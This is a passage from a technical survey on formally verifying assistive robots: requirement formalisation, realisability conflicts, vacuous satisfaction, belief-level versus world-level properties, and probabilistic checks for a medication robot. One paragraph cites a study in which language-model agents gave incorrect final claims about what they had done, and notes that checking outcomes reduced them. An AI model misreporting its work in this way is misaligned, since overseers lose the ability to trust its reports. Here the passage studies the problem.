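In requirement R103, the robot originally had to take corrective action "in a timely manner". The FRETISH version changed this to "within 30 seconds". In requirement R69, "timely" became "within 5 ticks", where a tick is one step of the model. The figures came from the dressing specialist's experience of laboratory experiments, because FRET can show that a number is missing but can't determine its value.

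An expert's estimate is a sensible first draft of a safety limit but weak support for it. R103 covers corrective action in general, but 30 seconds is far too long if a collar is pressing on the user's throat, while a crooked sleeve can wait a minute. To justify the limits better, engineers could establish how long a person can tolerate each problem without injury, subtract the time the robot needs to notice it, and set the limit below the remainder. They could record this reasoning in FRET's "Rationale" field, as the aircraft engine team did for its requirements.

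The 30 in the formula has no unit, so it means 30 seconds only if each timepoint lasts one second. A set of requirements that uses both ticks and seconds therefore needs a fixed tick length before anyone checks it.

Ten of the 117 requirements contain probabilities. S07_a originally required the robot to detect potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy", and the team turned this into a probability of at least 0.9. If the robot detected each potential collision independently with a probability of 0.9, it would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of detecting all of the next ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often potential collisions arise and how hard the arm can hit someone, and the requirement specifies neither.

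The formula for S07_a also does not express a 90% chance. Slightly simplified, it reads

□(potential collision → P≥0.9[detected])

P≥0.9[…] means that the statement in brackets has a probability of at least 0.9, given the current state. But "detected" is either true or false in the current state, so its probability is 1 or 0. The formula therefore requires the robot to detect every potential collision, and it would mean the same with 0.5 in place of 0.9. Mavridou and colleagues avoid putting the probability field directly before the response for this reason. They put it before the timing instead, but "immediately" adds nothing to the formula, so the problem returns. With "at the next timepoint", the formula would contain P≥0.9[○detected], and changing 0.9 to 0.5 would weaken the requirement.

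### Realisability and the conflict over confirming commands

Requirements that look reasonable one at a time can be impossible to satisfy together. A set is realisable if some program could satisfy all of it whatever the environment does. This is stricter than being free of contradictions. Take two requirements for the medication robot:

- When drug A is due, the robot releases it within 30 minutes.
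- If the carer has already given drug A by hand that day, the robot releases none until midnight.

A program can satisfy both requirements on most days. But if the carer gives the tablet at 07:40, the first requires a release at 08:00 and the second forbids it. The program cannot stop the carer from giving the tablet then, so the pair is unrealisable.

FRET passes this check to the model checker Kind2, after dividing the requirements into groups that depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues ran it separately for each category:

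| Category | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | Four groups unrealisable at the first timepoint; two time-outs; one crash |
| Team capabilities and authority | Three errors at the first timepoint; several time-outs |
| Control and coordination | Several errors at the first timepoint |
| Communication and decision support | Errors at the first timepoint; a conflict over confirming commands |
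| Information sharing and awareness | No problems found |
| Team performance monitoring (one requirement) | No problems found |

The errors at the first timepoint indicate missing assumptions about how the robot starts. Suppose the medication robot must release a due dose at once but must never release anything before someone has loaded the prescription. If a model can begin with a dose due and no prescription loaded, the robot must break one of these requirements at the first timepoint. Assuming that the carer loads the prescription before switching the robot on would solve this. The dressing team left the corresponding assumptions for future work. The time-outs are unresolved cases and don't count as passes.

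In the communication category, requirement C02_a conflicts with S02 and S03_b. C02_a requires the robot to immediately confirm any command that is ambiguous or risky. S02 requires the robot to use several modalities (channels of communication such as speech and touch) before it confirms an incomplete spoken command, and S03_b requires the same for commands given in overpowering background noise.

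Suppose the robot hears half a sentence, which is both incomplete and ambiguous. C02_a requires it to confirm the command at that timepoint. S02 forbids this because its "before" condition requires the robot to use several modalities first, so no program can satisfy both requirements. FRET ignores probabilities in this check, although S02 and S03_b each specify a probability of more than 0.9. Including the probabilities would not remove the conflict, because an immediate confirmation breaks the "before" condition in every possible future.

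The team proposed changing C02_a so that the robot must use several modalities before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but do not report the result, so it is unknown whether the repair worked. The three formulas are at least compatible now, because a robot that never confirms any command satisfies them all. But the new C02_a therefore no longer requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous command, which was the purpose of the original.

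The team checked each category separately, so conflicts between categories may also remain. Two other requirements from the same hazard as C02_a, on validating commands and preventing unsafe ones, belong to different categories.

### Deriving properties from failure rules

*Using Safety Analysis Techniques to Derive Safety Properties for Formal Verification* (Hassanpour, 2022), a master's thesis from Mälardalen University in Sweden, automates a different part of the work. The method starts from rules that describe how each component passes on failures. In one rule for a train's door controller, if the signal "leaving the station" fails to arrive, the controller fails to send the signal "lock the door". The method turns this rule into a contract that the output will not fail in this way if the input does not. It then translates the contract into an assertion for Afra, a model checker for programs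 written in the modelling language Rebeca, so safety engineers can obtain properties without writing temporal logic.

Hassanpour applied the method to train doors and to a pair of traffic lights, and all the assertions held. In a further experiment, Hassanpour sent the traffic lights' start signal a second time. Analysis in Afra showed that the controller's outputs became faulty if the repeat came less than 25 time units after the start. The failure rules had specified only that an unwanted start signal was harmful. The 25-unit threshold follows from the model, so it has a clearer basis than the dressing robot's 30 seconds.

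The train example shows how a derivation can go wrong between the contract and the formula. The contract concerns a missing lock signal, but the assertion is

¬(¬leaving ∧ lock)

which rules out a lock signal without a leaving signal. The danger is the reverse, a train that leaves with its door unlocked, and a controller that never locks the door passes the check. In the thesis's printed program, no instruction ever sets the controller's variable for the lock signal, so it stays false and the assertion cannot fail.

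The thesis also mentions a more important property, that the train must not leave with its door open, but the final list of four assertions omits it. Hassanpour acknowledges that the derived properties may not include the most interesting ones, such as those about relations between components.

### Properties for the medication robot

The formulas for the medication robot need to cover the deviations in its hazard table and avoid the problems described so far. They use one timepoint per minute and refer to what happens in the home rather than to the robot's log. Most of them concern drug A:

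- *due*: it is 08:00 and the doctor currently prescribes drug A (true for one minute a day)
- *out*: some of drug A falls into the tray in this minute
- *confirmed*: the camera reports that the patient has taken drug A
- *alert*: a message about drug A reaches the carer.

◇≤30 means "now or within the next 30 timepoints", and *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually becomes true and *p* stays true until then.

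| Deviation | Requirement | Formula | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | When drug A is due, it reaches the tray or the carer gets an alert | □(due → ◇≤30(out ∨ alert)) | 08:00 to 08:30 |
| Repetition | Once drug A has reached the tray, no more of it follows that day | □(out → ○(¬out U midnight)) | From release to midnight |
| Wrong drug | Any drug X that reaches the tray is on the doctor's current prescription | □(out(X) → prescribed(X)) | Every minute |
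| Wrong dose | Each release of drug A contains exactly 5 mg | □(out → 5 mg) | The minute of release |
| Early issue | No drug A reaches the tray before 08:00 | □(before 08:00 → ¬out) | 00:00 to 07:59 |
| Late issue | No drug A reaches the tray after 12:00 | □(after 12:00 → ¬out) | 12:01 to 23:59 |
| Intake not confirmed | After a release, the camera confirms intake or the carer gets an alert | □(out → ◇≤30(confirmed ∨ alert)) | 30 minutes from release |

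Drug B needs the same formulas with its own dose and times. In FRETISH, the first row would be "Upon due Robot shall within 30 minutes satisfy (out | alert)". The time windows are invented and are based on the earlier assumption that the patient can tolerate a delay of a few hours. For a real drug, a pharmacist would have to set them and record why.

The rules in the table exclude the failures that Winikoff's repaired formula allowed. Releasing two tablets stuck together breaks the dose rule, and a second release after a false "not taken" reading breaks the repetition rule. If the doctor has stopped drug A but the update was lost, releasing A breaks the wrong-drug rule. If the carer has put drug B in drug A's compartment, releasing B at 08:00 doesn't break the wrong-drug rule, because B is on the prescription, but it does break B's early-issue rule.

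The repetition formula counts only tablets from the dispenser, so the tablet the carer gives at 07:40 needs an extra rule: □(given by hand → (¬out U midnight)). This rule no longer conflicts with the omission formula, because the robot can send an alert instead of releasing a tablet.

The last row relies on the camera. If the camera wrongly reports "taken", the formula holds even though the tablet is still in the tray. Replacing *confirmed* with *taken*, meaning the patient has swallowed the tablet, would close this gap. But a robot with no other evidence could then satisfy the formula only by sending an alert after every dose, and the carer would soon stop reading the alerts.

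Several of the formulas also depend on facts that the robot cannot observe, such as the true time when its clock is wrong. A realisability check normally assumes that the program can observe all its inputs, so even if the whole table passed, the result would not apply to a robot whose clock runs three hours fast.

### A formula whose trigger never occurs

If the trigger of a requirement never occurs, the requirement holds whatever the robot does. This is called vacuous satisfaction.

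Suppose a modeller starts the medication robot with empty compartments and forgets to let the carer refill them. No tablet ever reaches the tray, so *out* is always false. The formula in the last row then behaves as follows, in a robot that sends no messages:

| Time | out | ◇≤30(confirmed ∨ alert) | out → ◇≤30(confirmed ∨ alert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | false | false | true |
| 08:01 | false | false | true |
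| Every later minute | false | false | true |

The model checker correctly reports that the formula holds, but in this model the patient never gets a dose and the carer never gets a message. A reader might wrongly conclude that the carer always hears about doses the patient has not taken. The assertion about the train door likewise holds because its trigger, the lock signal, never occurs.

Gleirscher and Calinescu check that a hazard can occur, and the same check works for triggers. The designers use the model checker to try to prove □¬out, which means that no tablet ever reaches the tray. This proof should fail. If it succeeds, they need to correct the model before trusting any formula that has *out* as its trigger.

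Probabilities can hide the problem when a trigger is possible but rare. If the whole implication must hold in at least 90% of runs, a robot whose response always fails still meets the requirement when the trigger occurs in fewer than 10% of runs. Mavridou and colleagues therefore attach the probability only to the timing and the response.

With empty compartments, six of the seven formulas in the medication table hold without the robot doing anything. Only the omission formula fails, and the robot can satisfy that one too by sending the carer a message every morning. A machine that never releases a tablet can therefore pass the whole table. The alert was meant as a fallback for mornings when the robot cannot or should not release the drug. An eighth formula restores that intention:

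□((due ∧ □≤30 able) → ◇≤30 out)

Here *able* means that the dispenser works, the compartment contains drug A and the carer has not already given it. The operator □≤30 means "now and for the next 30 timepoints". On such a morning, an alert is no longer enough and the tablet has to reach the tray by 08:30. This formula needs its own vacuity test because *able* is never true in the model with empty compartments.

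## Verifying the agent's decisions and verifying what happens

Most of the medication formulas describe events in the patient's home, such as a tablet falling into the tray. The robot's program has no direct access to those events, so it acts on its beliefs, for example that the dispenser's motor has completed a turn. A team can therefore try to prove either that the program chooses correctly given its beliefs or that the harmful event does not occur. If a belief is false, the program can choose correctly given its beliefs and still leave the patient untreated.

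### The argument for verifying decisions

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue for focusing verification on the program's choices. A conventional safety formula is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with □B(¬bad), where B(p) means that the agent believes p. Likewise, ◇good becomes ◇B(good).

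Their main reason is that nobody has an exact model of the world, and a modeller who tries to build one builds in many assumptions that users of the result cannot easily find. Checking a claim about the program's choices requires no such model, only knowledge of what information the program can receive.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, add a comparison with human operators. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examines this any further. With a program, engineers can prove what they have to assume about a pilot. They can also check that it never causes danger knowingly. For this, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose a rule that can be written as

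B(p → ◇bad) → ¬intends(p)

If the agent believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend p. A medication robot that believes a second tablet would cause an overdose must therefore never intend to release that tablet.

The formula □B(¬bad) means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is the weaker formula □¬B(bad). Poor sensors make the weaker formula easier to satisfy. Suppose "bad" means that a tablet is already lying in the tray when the robot releases another. A robot without a tray sensor has no belief about the tray, so it satisfies the weaker formula whatever the tray contains.

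Their cruise control example avoids this problem. It requires □(does(accelerate) → B(safe)), where does(x) means that the agent has just performed action x. The car may accelerate only if it positively believes that the distance to the car in front is safe. An equivalent rule would let the medication robot turn the dispenser only if it believes the tray is empty.

### Four steps from beliefs to the world

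Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not stop at beliefs. Their method has four steps:

1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its inputs and outputs.
2. Model check the agent in an unrestricted environment to establish a property φ.
3. Where necessary, add theorems or analyses of the environment as logical statements, and derive properties of the larger system.
4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If more becomes known about the environment, revise step 3.

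"Unrestricted" means the agent may receive any combination of inputs at any time, including physically impossible ones. If φ holds under these conditions and the list of inputs is complete, φ holds however the real world behaves.

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried after an earthquake. The model checker shows that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. This holds even if the robot's wheels are jammed, because the published program records the new position before it sends the command to move.

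Three assumptions connect this result to the world:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is.
- The person stays in one square.

A theorem prover used these assumptions and the checked property to prove that the robot will find the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the robot and a moving person might never be in the same square. The method states its assumptions explicitly, so an engineer who distrusts the wheels can see which one to challenge. In a detailed simulation, the same assumption might be hard to find in the code.

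### How MCAPL checks a program

Dennis and colleagues used the Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) framework. It combines the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages, with the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

One of the languages is Gwendolen, in which a programmer writes plans. A plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do. Two plans for the medication robot might look like this:

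```
+due(drugA)    : { ~B issued(drugA) }  <-  turn(drugA);
+turned(drugA) : { B due(drugA) }      <-  +issued(drugA), -due(drugA);
```

The first plan applies when the robot acquires the belief that drug A is due. If it does not believe it has already issued the drug, it turns the dispenser. The second plan applies when the motor signals a completed turn. The robot then adds the belief that it has issued drug A and removes the belief that the drug is due.

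AJPF checks such a program by running it on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to earlier states. Whenever the program requests new information, a small environment program chooses the inputs at random. AJPF explores every possible outcome of each random choice and checks each run against the property. The properties can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action, and to facts in a simulated environment.

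AJPF checks the code that will control the robot rather than a separate model of it, so no error can arise from a mismatch between the two. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the check takes place before operation and does not slow the robot down.

The method can find bugs that testing has missed. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a satellite control program that they had already tested in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Checking the program with AJPF led them to add plans for when information changes rapidly, such as when a new fault is reported in a repaired thruster.

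However, they simplified the timing by treating reasoning as instantaneous, so the inputs changed only when the agent acted. If a team modelled the medication robot this way, the check would miss cases where a message from the carer arrives after the program decides to turn the dispenser but before it does so.

### The jammed dispenser as a counterexample

Hazards concern the world, so a proof about the agent's beliefs may not exclude them. In the running example, the hazard is that drug A is overdue while the log shows it as issued. A formula that mentions only beliefs cannot express this mismatch, because whether the drug is actually overdue is a fact outside the program.

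Suppose a team checks two properties of the robot with the plans above. The model covers a single morning and leaves out the camera for now. As before, *due* means it is 08:00 and the doctor currently prescribes drug A, and *out* means some of drug A falls into the tray.

- Belief property: □(B(due) → ◇B(issued))
- Delivery property: □(due → ◇out)

The belief property needs the assumption that the motor's signal arrives after every turn. Otherwise AJPF would also explore runs in which the signal never arrives and the robot waits forever. The assumption holds for this motor, even when a tablet jams.

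At 08:00 the robot commands the dispenser to release drug A, the tablet jams, and the motor reports success:

| Time | due | out | B(due) | B(issued) | B(due) → ◇B(issued) | due → ◇out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | true | false | true | false | true | **false** |
| 08:01 | false | false | false | true | true | true |
| Every later minute | false | false | false | true | true | true |

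The belief property holds throughout because the robot believes from 08:01 that it has issued the drug, but the delivery property fails at 08:00 because no tablet ever reaches the tray.

AJPF would not find this failure in the unrestricted environment of step 2, which contains only the program's inputs and so leaves out the tray. To check delivery, a team has to add the tray to the simulated environment, along with a dispenser that can jam, as described in the fault model.

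Fisher, Dennis and Webster anticipate the objection by separating whether the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from how accurate those beliefs are. Other methods, such as testing the sensors, can answer the second question. For this robot, the missing claim is that a completed turn always puts a tablet in the tray. An engineer could refute that claim in minutes by blocking the outlet and watching the motor's signal. The reply is therefore sound as long as somebody writes the claim down and tests it. If a team publishes only the belief property, readers may mistake it for a result about what happens to patients.

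### A delivery sensor and its double fault

To close the gap, the designers could fit a light barrier below the outlet that detects falling tablets. They then change the second plan. After each turn, the program records drug A as issued only if the sensor reports a tablet, and otherwise sends the carer a message. Let *dropped* mean that a tablet has just fallen, so that B(dropped) is true when the program receives the sensor's report, and let *sent* mean that the program sends the message. The property to check is now

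□(B(due) → ◇(B(dropped) ∨ sent))

Three assumptions turn this into a result about the home. For simplicity, they treat reports and messages as instantaneous.

| Assumption | Formula | Faults that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows when the dose is due | □(due → B(due)) | Wrong clock, stale prescription |
| The sensor reports a tablet only if one has fallen | □(B(dropped) → out) | False "dropped" reading |
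| Every message reaches the carer | □(sent → alert) | Dead data link |

Together with the checked property, they imply

□(due → ◇(out ∨ alert))

so whenever drug A is due, it reaches the tray or the carer gets an alert. The middle row is the new assumption that comes with the sensor. The property language that Dennis and colleagues describe has no operator for time limits, so a team that wants the 30-minute deadline from the earlier formulas would have to put a clock in the model.

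Each assumption rules out particular faults, which means that the fault model determines whether a team may use it. If the fault model includes a false "dropped" reading, the check has to cover four cases:

| Jam | False "dropped" reading | What the robot believes | Tray | Alert to carer | due → ◇(out ∨ alert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Tablet dropped | Tablet | No | true |
| Yes | No | Nothing dropped | Empty | Yes | true |
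| No | Yes | Tablet dropped | Tablet | No | true |
| Yes | Yes | Tablet dropped | Empty | No | **false** |

The two faults together break the property, but neither does alone. An empty compartment has the same effect as a jam. The sensor is an improvement because a single jam no longer goes unnoticed, but the robot can still hold the same false belief as before.

If the camera is working, the program still messages the carer, so the carer gets no message only if there is a third fault, a false "taken" reading. But powder from crumbling tablets could cause the first two faults at once by clogging the outlet and blocking the light barrier, which would then register a tablet that never fell.

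If the designers also want the robot to turn the dispenser again when the sensor reports nothing, they need the converse assumption as well, □(out → B(dropped)). If the sensor misses a tablet that has fallen, a second turn puts a double dose in front of the patient, whereas an alert alone would only be a false alarm.

Recent experiments with software agents based on language models provide some evidence that checking outcomes helps. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared what agents reported at the end of a task with the actual state of the system. Checking the result reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the study's pooled scale, over 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). One model did not improve because it already reported its results cautiously. These agents worked through software interfaces, where the true state is easy to read, so a tray sensor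 in a kitchen may help less. Physical checks also depend on accurate sensors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory sensor that can still output a plausible number after a calibration fault.

### The Care-O-bot in the Robot House

The Care-O-bot is a wheeled robot with an arm and a tray. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in its Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors. A database of 31 default rules controls the robot's decisions, including when to answer the door and when to remind a person to take medicine. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014), Webster, Dixon and colleagues verified a model based on these rules.

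The researchers first rewrote each rule in "if … then" form and translated it into Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines. Most rules became a single "workframe", which lists the actions to perform when a condition holds. They added agents for the person, the house and a clock. A program called BrahmsToPromela then converted the whole model into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker.

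The team checked four properties:

1. If the robot believes the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it will eventually believe it is there.
2. The same applies to the sofa in the living room.
3. If the house believes that someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot will eventually believe that it is at the sofa and has asked whether the person wants to watch together.
4. If it is 5 p.m., the robot will eventually believe that medicine is due.

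In the model, the person could do one of six things at each step, such as moving to the kitchen, sending the robot there or doing nothing. The robot's control system was deterministic, so these choices produced all the variation.

*Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* later extended the study. It lengthened the scenario from six to nine hours and refined the third property so that the robot would ask at most once an hour. It then replaced the model of the person three times, using sensor data from someone who had lived in the house for about four and a half days.

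| Model of the person | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 study, six options | 652,573–746,497 | 20–31 s |
| Extended study, six options | 302,160–576,317 | 10–18 s |
| Refinement 1: recorded activities in fixed order | 45,272–114,501 | 3–8 s |
| Refinement 2: free choice of 26 activities | 1,122,836–1,300,161 | 104–111 s |
| Refinement 3: free choice of 133 combinations of activities | 4,248,201–4,587,998 | 848–872 s |

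The first refinement reproduced the recorded day event by event. The full log of 569 entries was too large for SPIN, so the team used the first 21 hours. This model covers only one course of events, but it lets engineers compare the model's behaviour with the real robot's over the same period. The second refinement restored free choice and offered more activities, but still treated them as mutually exclusive, although they often overlapped in the log. The third therefore combined simultaneous activities into single options, such as sitting in the dining area while having a meal and taking medicine.

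All four properties held in every model. The team concluded that each model adds some assurance, which is reasonable for the person's behaviour, but the refinements changed nothing else. The team assumed "complete sensor accuracy", so every agent believes whatever is true in the house. They also modelled no faults in the robot's components. One of the robot's rules lowers the tray, waits, and then records it as lowered. If the tray stuck but the software reported the movement as complete, the record would be false in the same way as the medication robot's log.

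The team took the properties from general requirements, such as that the robot should follow instructions and remind the person about medicine at the right time, rather than from a hazard analysis. The article describes the proof of the fourth property as showing that the robot will always remind the person to take medicine at 5 p.m., but the formula only requires the robot to believe that medicine is due. A robot that believed this but said nothing would still satisfy the formula. Applying "omission" to the reminder in a hazard analysis would probably have exposed this gap, because the team would have had to consider what happens if the person hears nothing.

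### Free sensors and competing tasks

The properties depended on a part of the environment that the three refinements had not changed. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the same robot's behaviours by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. They left out the person and let sensor values, such as those for the doorbell and the television, change freely at any moment. They included the robot's priorities and its rules about interruption. In the 2014 model, the doorbell never rang and only one behaviour could be triggered at a time.

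With these changes, the team could prove none of the 2014 properties. For example, an instruction to go to the kitchen may have no effect because a task with a higher priority comes first or interrupts the journey. Of seven new properties, three held and four failed, as the team had expected. Once the robot starts its open-fridge behaviour, it always gives the warning, because nothing can interrupt that behaviour. But the robot may never start it if somebody is at the door.

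The 5 p.m. medicine reminder has priority 50 and can be interrupted, so the fridge warning, which has priority 60, can stop the robot from reminding someone to take a tablet. By Winikoff's reasoning about the same two tasks, the reminder should have the higher priority. None of the seven properties concerns medicine, so the published results do not show whether the robot resumes the reminder afterwards.

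Some of the failures may be unrealistic. The model lets the sensors take any values, so it includes a doorbell that rings forever, which would keep any robot from finishing a less urgent task. A designer could add the assumption that the bell eventually stops and run the check again. Any remaining failures would be real scheduling problems.

One of the properties that held links the physical tray to the robot's record of it. If the robot raises its tray, the physical tray eventually goes up, and the internal flag later shows it as raised. The medication robot needs this sort of property. However, the team expected it to hold because nothing can interrupt the movement, and they describe no fault that would keep the tray down. The jammed dispenser shows how easily such a property fails once the model contains a fault.

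### The cost of realistic models

Dixon and colleagues' model had only 130,593 states, although it allowed more to happen in the house than the 2014 model did. They attribute the small size to writing the model by hand, which avoided features of Brahms that the robot did not need, and to leaving out timing details of 60 seconds or less. They also used 15-minute steps to count the hour before the robot asks about television. Those steps are precise enough for a question about television, but in a medication robot with a 30-minute limit, they could not distinguish a tablet that arrives after 29 minutes from one that arrives after 31.

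The satellite study shows how quickly the verification work grows when faults are included. Each satellite had thrusters in the x, y and z directions, and each thruster had a spare fuel line. All three results below assume that the satellite's planning software works, and the first two also assume that the plans succeed.

| Thrusters that can break | What the check established | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
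| None | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| x | The same, if changing the fuel line always repairs the thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The last row covers more faults but has a weaker conclusion. Dennis and colleagues also wanted the stronger result for all three thrusters, but the structure AJPF needed for the formula was too large to build in a reasonable time.

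Inputs multiply the possibilities in the same way. If the medication robot has five inputs that can each be true or false, AJPF may have to consider 2⁵ = 32 combinations whenever they change. Three changes give 32³ = 32,768 possible sequences, and a sixth input raises that to 64³ = 262,144. AJPF merges runs that reach the same state, but it has to execute the program to detect which ones do.

Verifying an agent by executing its real program is slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites a comparison in which SPIN verified a property in 65 seconds and AJPF took nine hours. SPIN checks a separate model, so its result applies to the robot only if the model matches the program. Dennis and colleagues have investigated using AJPF to generate a model for faster checkers, which could reduce the time without requiring anyone to translate the program by hand.

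Simplifying the model can make the result either too cautious or too optimistic. The cruise control model allows the driver to brake and accelerate at the same time. Such extra behaviours may cause false alarms, but a property that holds for every behaviour in the model also holds for the realistic ones. Leaving behaviours out is riskier. A proof that considers only failures of the x thruster does not apply when the y thruster fails, and the Care-O-bot results do not cover a second person in the house. A team that has to shrink its model should therefore report what it left out along with the result.

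### Newer tools for BDI agents

Several groups are working on alternatives to checking a finished program with AJPF. In *CAN-verify*, Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues (2023) translate BDI programs into bigraphs, which are diagrams of how things are nested and connected. A model checker then tests properties of the agent's beliefs. They list uncertainty as future work, so the tool does not yet address false sensor readings. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses logic to generate an agent's plans. ATL can express what an agent can achieve regardless of what other agents do, which would suit a robot that cannot control its patient.

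Properties about what an agent believes are still common. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The paper also suggests translating such formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. This would help carers and doctors, provided the translation keeps the word "believe". Leaving that word out turned the Care-O-bot's belief that medicine was due into a guarantee that it would remind someone.

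When exhaustive checking takes too long, developers can simulate the agents, as in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026). A simulation can include a detailed dispenser, tray and patient, so it can test whether the robot delivers the medicine as well as what the agent believes. But it covers only the runs that testers execute, and a jam that coincides with a false sensor reading may not occur in any of them unless they inject both faults.

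## Probabilities of failure and checks during operation

Any dispenser can jam, any sensor can give a false reading, and people ignore reminders. If the fault model allows these events to occur together, a model checker will reject the property that a missed dose never goes unnoticed. The result is the same whether the combination occurs every week or once in a century.

Probabilistic model checking replaces "never" with a limit on how likely an event may be. The simplest model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a transition system in which every step has a probability and the steps out of each state add up to 1. Engineers write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example,

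P≤0.01[F unnoticed]

requires the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "unnoticed" to be at most 1%. A tool such as PRISM calculates the probability from the model and compares it with the limit.

In other models, such as Markov decision processes, some steps are choices without a probability (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025, *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*). The tool can find the worst result that any series of choices produces. If the patient's response to reminders is such a choice, then in the worst case she ignores them all and the probability of a missed dose is 1. To get a more informative number, someone has to estimate how she will behave.

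### A missed dose that nobody notices

Suppose the patient misses the 08:00 dose with probability 0.05. The camera detects a missed dose with probability 0.9, and the robot then messages the carer. The probability that she misses the dose and nobody notices is

0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.005

or one dose in 200, which is within the 1% limit. Over a year of daily doses, this still amounts to about 1.8 unnoticed misses. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or about 84%. A limit per dose therefore means little until someone works out what it allows over the months of use.

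The result changes if both failures share a cause, such as steam, which makes tablets stick and fogs the camera. Suppose the kitchen is steamy on one morning in ten.

| Mornings | Share of mornings | Probability of a missed dose | Probability that the camera detects it | Unnoticed misses, as a share of all doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Steamy | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.032 |
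| All | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 (average over mornings) | 0.032 |

The patient still misses 5% of her doses and the camera still works on 90% of mornings, but the camera detects only 36% of the doses she misses. As a result, more than six times as many misses go unnoticed, and the robot exceeds the limit. The first calculation is correct only if the camera detects 90% of missed doses, and a test that averages over all mornings does not measure that rate. Engineers can model the shared cause by adding a step that decides whether the morning is steamy before either failure can occur.

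### Where the probabilities come from

Dispensers already in homes record some of the necessary data. *Novel remote electronic medication supply model for opioid-dependent outpatients with polypharmacy*, a case study, reports the logs of two patients. One forgot four doses in 655 monitored days (0.6%), and the other forgot none in 911. The device made technical errors with 4.0% and 7.2% of their doses, and staff resolved most of these errors remotely.

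These figures are a weak basis for a safety limit. Even if every day is independent, observing no forgotten doses in 911 days is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The second patient's log is missing 42 days because of technical problems with the dispenser, and a patient may be especially likely to miss a dose on such days. The logs record what the machine dispensed, not whether the patient swallowed it. Two patients also cannot represent everyone who might use a medication robot.

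Detection rates are also hard to establish. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* describes a dispenser with sensors that monitor whether the patient takes the medicine, which is especially important in dementia. Its developers tested it in a laboratory on 20 staff and students aged 20 to 60, none of whom had dementia. The results are evidence of how the sensors perform under favourable conditions, but the detection rate of 0.9 used in the calculation has to hold for confused patients at home.

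### The dressing robot's decisions during operation

A robot can also correct its estimates while it works. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, designed a controller that does this when a garment snags. They drew on the same 2021 hazard analysis as the dressing robot's FRETISH requirements. Four hazards shaped their constraints: the robot may abort the task, fail to complete it reliably, overlook a snag that is getting worse, or take too long to recover. They wrote five requirements:

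| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The probability of aborting the task stays below 10% | P<0.1[F *abort*] |
| H2 | The robot completes the dressing in more than 90% of cases | P>0.9[F *complete*] |
| H3 | The expected cost of an undetected snag stays within a limit | 10 × P(F *undetected*) ≤ limit |
| H4 | The robot resolves snags as often as possible | Maximise 10 × P(F *resolved*) |
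| H5 | It finishes within the planned time in more than 95% of cases | P>0.95[F≤T *complete*] |

The factor of 10 in H3 and H4 is a cost or reward that the team chose.

The model is a Markov chain with ten stages. During dressing, the robot may continue normally, notice a possible snag or overlook one that is getting worse. After noticing a snag, it can ask the user for help or try to free the garment itself. If this works, dressing resumes. Otherwise, the robot may try again or abort.

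The chain is parametric, meaning that it uses letters such as p₂, the probability of detecting a snag, in place of numbers. Before operation, PRISM and a companion tool, PARAM, derive a formula for each result in terms of these letters. The robot then only has to insert its latest estimates into the formulas, which takes far less computing than running a model checker. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) had described model checking as too demanding for use during operation.

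After *k* observations, the robot updates an estimate as follows:

new estimate = c₀/(c₀ + k) × initial estimate + k/(c₀ + k) × weighted share of observations

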